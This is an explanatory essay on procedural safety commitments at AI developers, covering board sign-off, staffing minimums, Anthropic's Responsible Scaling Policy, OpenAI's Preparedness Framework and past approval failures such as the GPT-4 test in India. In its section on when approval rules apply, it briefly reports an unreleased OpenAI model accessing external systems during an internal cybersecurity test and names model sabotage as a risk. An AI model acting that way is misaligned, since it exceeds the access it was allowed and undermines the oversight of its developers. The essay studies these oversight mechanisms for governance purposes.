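# Board sign-off, safety staffing minimums and other procedural commitments in AI companies

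## What procedural commitments are and why they were proposed

Procedural commitments are promises an AI developer makes about how it will make decisions, such as who must approve the release of a new model, how many people or how much money will go to safety work, and what staff must record. They differ from substantive commitments, which are promises about outcomes, such as not releasing a model unless a stated safeguard is in place. Large AI companies have published both kinds since 2023, at first without any law requiring them to.

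In early 2026 Williams and Freund, two researchers at GovAI, an organisation that studies AI governance, reviewed a new safety policy from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they thought the policy contained too few firm promises and suggested that the company make more procedural commitments. Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its published safety goals, and could require board sign-off before it deployed any model above a certain capability level. They wrote that such steps "would be relatively low-cost but would meaningfully increase accountability".

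That is almost the entire proposal, which is an aside in a long review. Williams and Freund did not specify a headcount, a sum of money or a capability level, and they gave no argument for the low cost or the benefit they claimed. The proposal still deserves attention because it offers a partial way around a problem that had just led Anthropic to drop a much stronger promise.

A board of directors oversees a company's management. It appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them, but it does not run the business from day to day. A board committee is a small group of directors to which the full board assigns one subject, commonly audit or pay. A safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Most frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are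 defined levels of dangerous ability, such as the ability to give someone with an undergraduate science degree significant help in making a biological weapon. Once a model reaches a threshold, the developer has committed to taking extra precautions.

### How safety frameworks spread

Most frameworks grew out of an idea that Holden Karnofsky helped develop in 2023 and calls an if-then commitment. In a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, he wrote that its general form is that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if it needs time to put them there. His main example was a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on building chemical or biological weapons. A developer could release such a model only in a form from which a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and would have to store it where terrorists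 were highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that could not meet these conditions should not release the model, or even keep it.

Anthropic published the first framework of this sort in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted broadly similar ones, which Anthropic (2026) counted as one of its policy's successes. OpenAI's framework was firmer than Google DeepMind's. It ruled out deploying any model that OpenAI still rated above "medium" risk after safeguards, while Google DeepMind could either put a model on hold or add further protocols.

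Governments then took up the idea. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France. They included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. The text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains both substantive and procedural promises. In the strongest, which is substantive, the companies promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Under a separate heading on accountability, they promised to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to carrying out the rest. The text gives no measure of "sufficient", so a company could claim to have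 kept that promise however few people it assigned to the work.

Four more companies joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, the nonprofit that had worked out the original idea with Karnofsky, found twelve published frameworks by March 2025. Eight included conditions for halting deployment, and seven included conditions for halting development. Ten addressed accountability, by which METR meant an intention to set up internal and external oversight. Promises of oversight were already slightly more common than promises to halt, though the survey covered only what companies had written, not what they did. California, New York and the European Union have since moved to require such frameworks by law.

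### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Earlier versions of Anthropic's RSP tied capability thresholds to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, dealt mainly with models that might help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. It required automatic filters on what users ask and what the model answers, and better protection against theft of the model. If Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place in time, it would pause.

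The promise to pause always had an exception. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival heading for global catastrophe. The policy's second version, in October 2024, widened the exception considerably, as Williams and Freund note. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. Many readers still took the promise as binding. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) accepted that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. By then he worked for the company and had led the rewriting of the policy.

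Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed the language about pausing. It separated what Anthropic would do whatever its rivals did from what it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic promised to maintain its own ASL-3 protections. The policy recommended that all companies have security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, which the old policy had presented as Anthropic's own future obligation. Anthropic also withdrew its promise to make an affirmative case, once a model could automate the work of a junior AI researcher, that it had reduced the resulting risks to an acceptable level.

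Two promises to delay remain, and both depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has a clear lead in models powerful enough to double the pace of AI progress, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until it can too. The company also took on new duties to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it assesses the dangers of its models and explains why it is going ahead, and to keep a public Roadmap of nonbinding safety goals. Anthropic has revised the policy four times since, most recently in July 2026.

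Anthropic made the change mainly because of a collective-action problem. The total danger from AI depends on what all developers do. If one careful company stops to build safeguards while the rest carry on, the least careful set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. Some of the safeguards were also more than any single company could achieve. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had judged that security against the most capable state attackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

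The thresholds had also turned out to be blurry. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that it was high either. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections in May 2025 as a precaution. Karnofsky wrote that more than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence of high risk. He had expected the evidence to alarm governments into acting at some point, but this had not happened.

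Karnofsky described another problem, which was harder for outsiders to see. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to stop or slow down, perhaps for years. Staff therefore felt enormous pressure to conclude that the model had not crossed it. He did not think the company had made unreasonable calls. But a process in which one possible answer would shut down much of the business is a poor way to assess risk, and the problem would have grown as models improved.

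Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* criticized Anthropic for abandoning commitments, including one not to move ahead where doing so would be dangerous. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees insisting, on more than a dozen occasions, that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky answered that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what to whom. A more basic objection in that discussion was that a company that can rewrite a promise whenever it likes has not really made one. This applies to procedural promises too. Anthropic's board approves changes to the RSP, so it could delete a rule requiring its own approval, just as it approved the removal of the pause.

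Williams and Freund had mixed views of the change. Their first reaction was rather negative, and they still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They came to see it more favorably after comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, falling behind. It could have kept the promise and invoked the exception when the time came, which would have tempted it to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small even when it was not. Or it could admit that it would probably not pause, and offer something else instead. They preferred the admission, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They still objected that Anthropic set its own goals and assessed its own work, and that it had made few promises that held regardless of what competitors did. They gave minimum staffing and board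 sign-off as examples of promises it could have added.

The examples fit Anthropic's own argument rather well, although Williams and Freund do not say so explicitly. A company that pauses while its rivals continue loses ground to them, whereas holding a board vote on a release delays it by perhaps a few days. The collective-action problem is therefore a serious reason not to promise a unilateral pause, but hardly a reason not to promise a vote. A minimum for safety staffing or investment sets a company back more than a vote does, since people and computing power assigned to safety cannot be used for anything else, but still much less than stopping would.

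### Promises about outcomes and promises about decisions

The vote is cheap, however, because it leaves the outcome open. Take two rules that a developer might adopt for models above some capability threshold:

- *Substantive:* no release without safeguard X.
- *Procedural:* no release without the board's approval.

Suppose a new model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and safeguard X is a filter that blocks such conversations. The filter is not ready, and a competitor will launch a similar model next week. Under the substantive rule, the developer has to wait. If it releases the model anyway, anyone who knows the filter is missing can tell that it broke the rule. Under the procedural rule, management takes the decision to the board. The directors hear that the filter is a month away and that customers are leaving, and they vote to release. The developer has then kept its commitment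 while releasing a dangerous model without the filter.

A developer can also break a procedural promise without endangering anyone, for example by releasing a harmless model without the required vote. A careful company could therefore do worse in a compliance audit than a reckless one. Anthropic acknowledges this limit in its own arrangements. About once a year it commissions an outside review of whether it kept its main procedural commitments, and it says the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A clean result would show that the required people had approved the required documents, but not whether they should have.

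A substantive rule still requires someone to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the filter works well enough to count as safeguard X. When the evidence is as ambiguous as Anthropic found it to be in biology, how much a substantive promise constrains the developer depends largely on who makes those judgements, what they have read beforehand and what they stand to lose. Procedural commitments can contribute most in these cases. A developer can also combine substantive and procedural commitments by promising not to release a model until the board has found a named safeguard adequate. Directors would then have to formally endorse a factual claim that might later prove false, which is harder than approving a release in general terms.

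A company may also act cautiously without having promised to. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic delayed its newest model by six weeks to strengthen protections against its use for hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, added that he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development as a whole "both infeasible and undesirable", but argued that the company needed to slow down enough to proceed safely. The removal of the pause language therefore did not rule out delays in practice, but without a commitment, outsiders have no grounds for expecting another one.

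### What accountability consists of

Williams and Freund claimed a gain in accountability, but the word is often used loosely. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complained in 2007 that it had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, he wanted a definition narrow enough to settle whether a given official or agency in the European Union was accountable. He defined accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

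Each part of the definition is something to look for in an AI company. The *actor* is whoever must answer for a decision; for a model release, that would usually be the chief executive and the managers who recommended it. The *forum* is the particular person or body they answer to, such as a board, a regulator or a court. The actor owes the forum *information*, which here would include unfavourable test results and delays to safeguards. *Questioning* means that the forum can challenge what it hears. *Consequences* can be formal or informal, and Bovens includes both a veto over the actor's decision and bad publicity. They must be a real possibility, even if the forum never imposes them.

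Transparency alone does not provide accountability in Bovens's sense. Publishing a Risk Report informs everyone, but it does not by itself create a body that can demand answers from Anthropic and act on them. Board sign-off comes closer because it has an identifiable actor and forum, and the board's power to refuse counts as a consequence. Anthropic already requires sign-off in limited circumstances. Its board must approve a Risk Report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models pose anyway.

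Bovens treats accountability as happening after the fact and distinguishes it from control, which includes giving orders in advance. A board vote before a release looks more like control, but he allows for a mixed case. Before ministers leave for a European summit, a parliamentary committee may make them explain the position they intend to take, and may force them to change it if the explanation is not convincing. He cites the Danish parliament's committee on European affairs as a very active example. A board would likewise hold managers to account if it made them defend a planned release and could force them to change it, but not if it approved the papers without discussion.

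For Bovens, the first question is always *to whom* the actor must answer. The GovAI proposal is modest in this respect, because board sign-off makes managers answer to directors but does not make the company answer to the people a dangerous model might harm. From their side, the directors are part of the organisation that owes the explanation.

The staffing floor fits the definition less well. A minimum number of safety researchers may do a lot of good because more people are looking for problems, but it creates no forum and gives nobody a basis for questioning the company. It contributes to accountability only if the company reports the number to someone who can object when it falls short. Williams and Freund made the same claim for both measures, but it is much easier to defend for board sign-off.

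Accountability may have much of its effect before any forum meets. Bovens observes that actors who expect a bad judgement often adjust their plans in advance, and Karnofsky reports something similar from inside Anthropic. When the company activated its ASL-3 protections, it wrote a report for its board and the public on why it believed the protections met the standard. Afterwards, when staff considered loosening a filter or exempting a customer from it, someone would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. Karnofsky thought this discouraged changes that added risk, though it did not rule any of them out. He is describing his own employer and a report he helped to write, and he does not say how many decisions came out differently. Still, the duty to explain changes, without any promise about the outcome, seems to have affected what people did in this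 case.

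## Who must approve a model, and how approval works

The one-line rule "the board must approve each release" leaves most of the procedure open. A complete rule specifies the event that starts the procedure and requires an evidence file with test results, a description of the safeguards and an estimate of the remaining risk. It matters whether the person who prepares that file also wants the launch. The rule should specify who decides and by what vote, since one worried member's objection carries very different weight under a majority vote, a unanimity requirement or a decision by the chair alone. It should also require a written record of what the deciders knew and why they agreed, and state its exceptions, because a company under pressure will look for exceptions first.

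Williams and Freund named only two of these elements, the trigger and the decider. The companies' own procedures are more detailed, but they mostly give the board a smaller role than the two researchers wanted.

### Four strengths of board role

Directors can take part in a release decision in four ways, here from weakest to strongest:

- *Told afterwards.* Management decides and then informs the directors, who can criticise the decision and ask for changes next time.
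- *Told beforehand.* The directors hear of the plan in time to object, but management may go ahead regardless.
- *Able to reverse.* The directors can overrule management. If they do nothing, management's decision stands.
- *Required to consent.* Management may not release the model until the directors have agreed.

The difference between requiring a board's consent and giving it the power to reverse a decision matters most when the board does nothing. If the documents arrive late or the directors are busy, a company that needs consent has to wait, while one whose board can only reverse decisions releases the model anyway. Requiring consent also normally leaves a recorded vote that directors can be asked to defend. If the board only has the power to reverse, a director can leave the documents unread and never have to vote.

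The power to reverse a decision also depends on timing. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, although someone may have misused it by then. It cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Almost any board can eventually overrule its managers, because it can dismiss the chief executive. A safety framework helps when it ensures that directors learn of a decision early enough, and in enough detail, to use that power.

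### OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff run automated tests before a release and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model reaches a threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could lead to severe harm and, for each one, describes the safeguards, how well they work and what risk remains. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

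Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from across the company. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. The framework doesn't describe a vote, and the chair makes any final decisions the group needs. OpenAI Leadership, which in the framework means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the chair and members for one-year terms and can reappoint them.

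Under the framework, leadership then makes "all final decisions", including whether to accept the remaining risk. It can also decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". OpenAI sets no conditions for doing so, such as an emergency or a duty to explain afterwards. The framework's only fast track is for dangers that develop quickly and require an urgent response from the group.

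The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) sits above Leadership. It has "visibility into processes", can review decisions and can demand reports. The board may reverse a decision or order a different course, so on the four-part scale it is a board able to reverse. The framework sets no deadline for Leadership to inform the committee and does not require a release to wait for the committee's answer.

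Press reports have often put the board's role more strongly. When OpenAI published the first version of the framework in December 2023, CNN ran Thorbecke's *OpenAI says board has final say on safety of new AI models*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023) reported more exactly that the board could hold back a model the company's leadership had deemed safe. Almost three years later, Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, wrote that the SSC had the final decision on whether OpenAI released new models such as Astra, released the week before.

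The committee has the final say in that no manager can overrule it, but OpenAI's framework does not require its agreement for every release. Other descriptions of the SSC also concern powers to intervene. When OpenAI made the committee an independent oversight body, The Decoder reported that it could delay releases until the company had addressed safety concerns. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's restructuring, describes an ability to require precautions "up to and including halting model releases". It adds that the committee's chair has testified to delaying some. The committee must have known about at least those releases in advance, so its oversight is probably stronger in practice than the framework requires. It may even vote on every major model, but the published procedure does not oblige it to.

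OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, issued in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, refers readers to the same procedure for details of how the company governs deployment. It improves the written record by requiring OpenAI to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A later reader can then check whether the justification still holds. For instance, if it assumed that a filter would block nearly all requests for help with a pathogen, and testers then found an easy way round the filter, the approval would lose its basis. The framework does not specify who must sign the justification.

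OpenAI's directors also have a limited role in changing the rules. Material updates to the newer framework go to the SSC "for oversight". For changes to the Preparedness Framework, the advisory group makes a recommendation and Leadership decides, as usual. Anthropic's board, by contrast, must approve any change to the RSP. In August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

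OpenAI has proposed a much stricter vote for training, as opposed to release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* reports that a colleague then writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the safety argument, and the training team has to reply. The file goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can stop the run.

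The voting rule can matter as much as the choice of voters. Suppose three reviewers each have an independent 20% chance of noticing a serious problem. If any one of them can stop the run, the chance of stopping it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If two must object, the chance is only about 10%. But single vetoes also produce more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to one sound run in twenty, a single-veto rule stops about 14% of sound runs, compared with less than 1% under a majority rule.

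Real reviewers read the same file and will tend to miss the same things, so their judgments are not independent and extra vetoes are less useful than the calculation suggests. The dissent report helps by giving them a second account of the evidence. However, all the listed reviewers are executives, and the SSC gets access to the file but no vote. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, and it describes full safety cases, which are complete evidence-based arguments that the risk is acceptable, as an "aspirational north star".

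### Anthropic

Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which Anthropic still listed as current in December 2026, applies its formal approval procedure to each Risk Report rather than to each release. Internal experts assess the risks and draft the report. Other staff, and usually some trusted outsiders, comment on its methods and gaps. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment.

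After approving the report, the two of them "promptly" share it and their decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. The directors are therefore ordinarily told after the decisions are made. They receive the internal feedback with the report, so they can see what staff objected to. Anthropic must also share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, any of whom can report a suspected breach of the policy.

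The rule is much stricter when the decision to go ahead relies on marginal risk analysis, the argument that a model adds little danger given the AI systems others already supply. If that argument plays a "major role", both the board and the LTBT must explicitly approve the Risk Report. Requiring their consent here is sensible because a company competing with others can almost always point to a rival, and its managers have an obvious interest in finding the comparison convincing.

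But Anthropic does not define "major role". The bar for disclosure is lower. If Anthropic judges the risk from the whole industry to be high and justifies going ahead even "partly" by marginal risk, it must use the report to compare its models with competitors' and explain what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic could therefore use the marginal risk argument, make these disclosures and still not need the board's consent. The policy also makes the RSO responsible for judgement calls about its interpretation, so the RSO may help decide whether the final decision passes from the RSO and one other person to the board.

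OpenAI treats the same argument differently. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements without a board vote, but only if it judges that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledges the change publicly and remains more protective than the other developer. These conditions are mostly about the outcome and give outsiders something to compare. Anthropic instead relies on two bodies to examine the reasoning, and a company could adopt both approaches.

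Anthropic's consent rule also has a timing problem. A Risk Report covers the models that are public on a date up to 30 days before publication. Reports can be six months apart, so a model released just after that date might not appear in one for about seven months. If the model is significantly more capable than all those whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed, the company must publish a separate analysis when it releases the model. But the policy sets out the steps for approval by the chief executive, the board and the LTBT only for Risk Reports. For a release between reports, the clearest requirement is that the RSO approve "relevant model development or deployment decisions".

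Directors may also have to decide before they have read an outside opinion. Anthropic must obtain an external review if the LTBT asks for one, or if a report covers models above the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the LTBT receiving it, and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will work towards having the review finished before the board and the LTBT consider the report, and that it may later require this. Since April 2026 the LTBT has had the power to request a review and approve the choice of reviewers, but in ordinary cases it has no vote on the decision.

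Anthropic once intended to give its directors a different role, approving the tests in advance. It dropped the idea in October 2024, saying that its most accurate tests changed too often for this to be practical. Prior approval would have made it harder to choose tests after seeing which ones a model passed.

### Other developers, and a scoring of the texts

The other large developers have written less about their boards. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council approve the company's response when a model nears a threshold. Meta's framework of the same month leaves approval to a leadership team. Microsoft's framework leaves it to the executives responsible for AI governance or their delegates, and mentions the board only as part of the company's general oversight. xAI's August 2025 framework makes particular staff members responsible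 for particular risks. None of the four gives directors a defined part in the release of an individual model, so none clearly reaches even the lowest strength on the scale.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Scores for board oversight varied much more. OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver scored 90%, Anthropic scored 25%, and the other nine companies scored 10% or less.

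These scores measure what companies have written about oversight, so they depend on how well a document is drafted and not on how attentive the directors are. They also do not closely follow the four strengths. OpenAI scored 90% although nothing requires its board's consent. Under Naver's framework, the board or its risk committee makes the final decision, but only on issues that a staff working group chooses to send. Naver's score would be the same even if the group never sent any.

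The study came out in December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy, so the 25% does not reflect the current consent rule. It is still useful evidence that directors had almost no written role at most of these companies, where a promise of board sign-off would have been a real change.

### When the rule applies

Most sign-off rules apply only once a company plans to release a model, so the board may not vote until the company has spent months using the model to write software and run experiments. Some of the most serious risks arise in that period, including theft of the model and sabotage by the model itself. In August 2026, eWeek reported, an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during an internal cybersecurity test, too early for a release vote to have prevented it.

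Both companies have extended their rules to internal use to some degree. OpenAI's rules cover agents it uses only internally if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. Models it rates Critical, its highest level of danger, also need safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, each with its own protections. The September guidelines apply even earlier, since they require a safety argument before a training run continues.

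Anthropic includes an internal model in its Risk Reports if the model could pose significantly greater risks than earlier models did, either from misalignment (pursuing goals its developers did not intend) or from automated research. This includes at least any model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model's risks are significantly greater, and must assess in the next Risk Report whether the decision to use the model was reasonable. These duties apply after use has begun. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on a review process before internal deployment, but the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) does not give the board a vote at that stage.

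Small updates raise a different difficulty, because developers constantly adjust their models and connect them to new tools. Directors who had to vote on every change would soon stop reading the papers. But if only models released under a new name needed a vote, a company could reach a dangerous level of capability through a series of small updates without one. OpenAI's policy covers updates that bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability" and changes in the conditions of use, such as letting customers train the model further or releasing its weights. The advisory group decides unclear cases. But staff have to test an update to find out whether it has brought such an increase. If a model stayed below OpenAI's thresholds, the company ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for modified versions unless it has reason to suspect a significant increase in capability.

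Anthropic's wording handles gradual change better. The company must publish a separate analysis if a new model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly, so small steps add up. Five successive updates that each raised some measure of ability by 10% would leave the model 61% above the last one analysed, even if no single update looked important. A board sign-off rule could likewise compare each new model with the last one the directors approved.

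Even when a trigger is well drafted, someone has to decide whether a model has reached it. At OpenAI, the advisory group decides this from test results and what the framework calls "holistic judgment". Anthropic's policy mostly uses "we" for whoever decides. If either company's board had to approve every model above a threshold, it would learn from employees which models those were. Later sections examine the pressure on those employees to say that a model is not above the threshold.

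Some thresholds are hard to apply even in good faith. Anthropic counts its threshold for automated AI research as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also counts the threshold as met if the pace of AI progress has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly in large part because of such automation. The company reworded this definition in April and again in July 2026, and it admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July wording, a model could dramatically speed up research without crossing the threshold if other factors slowed progress by as much. The definition helps determine when a Risk Report needs an external review.

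A company can make the procedure depend less on such judgements. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it had become increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed an earlier version of the threshold, and that doing so required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It had therefore committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Staff still had to compare two models, but this is much easier than deciding whether a model could do a researcher's job.

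A company can also act on a threshold when it cannot show that a model is below it, as OpenAI says it has done with models out of caution. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on a few days' test results and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. By September it had more evidence, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* stated that the model met the threshold. Company staff made both findings, and the framework does not require a director or an outsider to confirm them.

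A trigger based on computing power leaves less to interpretation. The laws behind OpenAI's newer framework use specific amounts of computing power to decide which models they cover, and an outside auditor could check such a figure. But computing power is a crude measure of danger. OpenAI noted in 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before. A board could combine the two methods by considering every model above a fixed amount of computing power, plus any other model that staff place above a capability threshold. It could also require its own approval for any finding that a large model is below the capability threshold, since that is the most convenient answer.

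### What a review is worth

Whether sign-off is worthwhile depends on both the time it takes and how many bad releases it prevents. The following calculation illustrates this with invented figures, in units that could stand for money or any other measure of harm.

Suppose 10% of the models management wants to release have a serious flaw, and each flawed release causes a loss of 1,000 units. Without board review, the expected loss per proposed release is 0.10 × 1,000, or 100 units. A board that catches half of the flawed models reduces this to 50, while one that catches only 5% of them reduces it to 95.

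The review may also change how staff behave. If they relax because they expect the board to find any mistakes, the share of flawed models might rise to 11%. If they take more care because they will have to defend their work, as Karnofsky thought Anthropic's staff did, the share might fall to 9%.

| Expected loss per release | 9% of models flawed | 10% flawed | 11% flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No board review | – | 100 | – |
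| Board catches 5% of flawed models | 85.5 | 95 | 104.5 |
| Board catches half of flawed models | 45 | 50 | 55 |

Whether the weak board helps depends on how staff respond. If they relax slightly, the loss rises to 104.5 units, more than with no review. If they take slightly more care, the loss falls to 85.5, and about two-thirds of that gain comes from the extra care rather than from flaws the directors find. The strong board is worth having in every case. If flaws rise to 11%, a board must catch at least one in eleven flawed models, or about 9%, to offset the increase.

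Waiting for the board's vote delays every release, including those of sound models. If each delay adds a loss of 3 units, the weak board's benefit shrinks from 5 units to 2. Suppose the board also wrongly holds up one in ten sound models, losing 30 units each time. Since 90% of the models are sound, this adds 0.9 × 0.1 × 30, or 2.7 units. The total loss is then 100.7 units, slightly more than without a review. With the same losses added, the strong board's total is 55.7 units, which is still a large improvement.

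The board's catch rate is likely to be the hardest figure to raise. Directors see only the models that management has already decided to release, so the obvious failures are gone. If they read the same file as management and have no technical expertise, they are unlikely to notice what management missed. They would need some combination of technical knowledge, time and independent advice. OpenAI's board gained some technical knowledge in September 2026, when the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the board and the SSC. Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he hoped to "provide expertise and assistance" to the committee, whose role he described as overseeing risk management.

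Such help takes money and time. If a board needs its own technical staff and several weeks per model to catch half of the flaws, the review might cost 20 units instead of 3. The expected loss would then be 70 units, far below the 98 units for a quick vote that catches 5% of them.

A review that benefits the public could still be a net loss for the company, because the company bears the cost of the delay while most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. If the company bore only 5% of the loss from a flawed release, or 50 units, its expected loss without a review would be 5 units. A board that caught half of the flawed models would save the company 2.5 units, less than the 3-unit cost of even the quick vote. A developer that counted only its own losses would therefore reject a review that saved the company and the public combined a net 47 units per release.

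In their proposal, Williams and Freund do not specify whether Anthropic should promise a short vote on management's papers or a well-informed review with time to find mistakes. The vote would probably be as small a burden as they expected, but the review would have a better chance of adding the accountability they hoped for.

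## What happened when AI companies applied their approval rules

In 2021, before any safety framework existed, OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) to review powerful models before release. The DSB was a committee of the two companies, not part of either one's board of directors. Microsoft later described it to the British government, which had asked developers for their safety policies. A model that reached a capability threshold the companies had agreed on needed a review before its first release or its use in another product. Microsoft wrote that the companies had used this process for several models, including GPT-4, which OpenAI launched in March 2023.

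### GPT-4 and the Deployment Safety Board

In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India before the DSB had reviewed it. The test came up again at the 2026 trial of Musk v. OpenAI, in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused the company of betraying its nonprofit mission. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, the former OpenAI employee Rosie Campbell testified that the model had not posed a huge risk, but that the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful" so that people could rely on its safety processes later.

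OpenAI advised against the test in India and Microsoft went ahead without clearance, according to a New Yorker investigation summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. The investigation drew on more than a hundred interviews and on internal documents. In June 2024, Microsoft at first denied that the test had involved GPT-4. It then confirmed to the New York Times that Bing had run a small trial of an early version, and said the DSB had approved it only afterwards.

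On paper, the DSB's rule was of the strictest kind, because it required the committee's approval before a model could be deployed. But Microsoft already had the model, and its staff could evidently give users access without first showing anyone an approval. The rule did not change the outcome, and no public account mentions a penalty for breaking it.

OpenAI's directors could not object to the India test because nobody had told them about it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, lists the test among the reasons the board came to distrust Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In Hagey's fuller account, the independent directors found out when an employee stopped one of them on the way out of a six-hour board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned the test.

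Hagey also reports that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the board that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who was then a director, asked for the paperwork and found that the DSB had approved only one. In a May 2024 interview, she accused Altman more broadly of repeatedly giving the board inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had. As a result, she said, directors could not judge how well those processes worked. Fortune (2024) covered the interview as her first long public account of Altman's dismissal in November 2023.

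A similar disagreement in 2023 ended differently. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said in a sworn deposition that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had decided a new model did not need to go to the DSB. She testified that this was false, AI Directory reported. She checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's top lawyer, and sent the model to the DSB anyway. Other accounts identify the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4. If Murati's testimony is right, this is the clearest known case of someone at an AI company following an approval rule after a more senior person had said it didn't apply.

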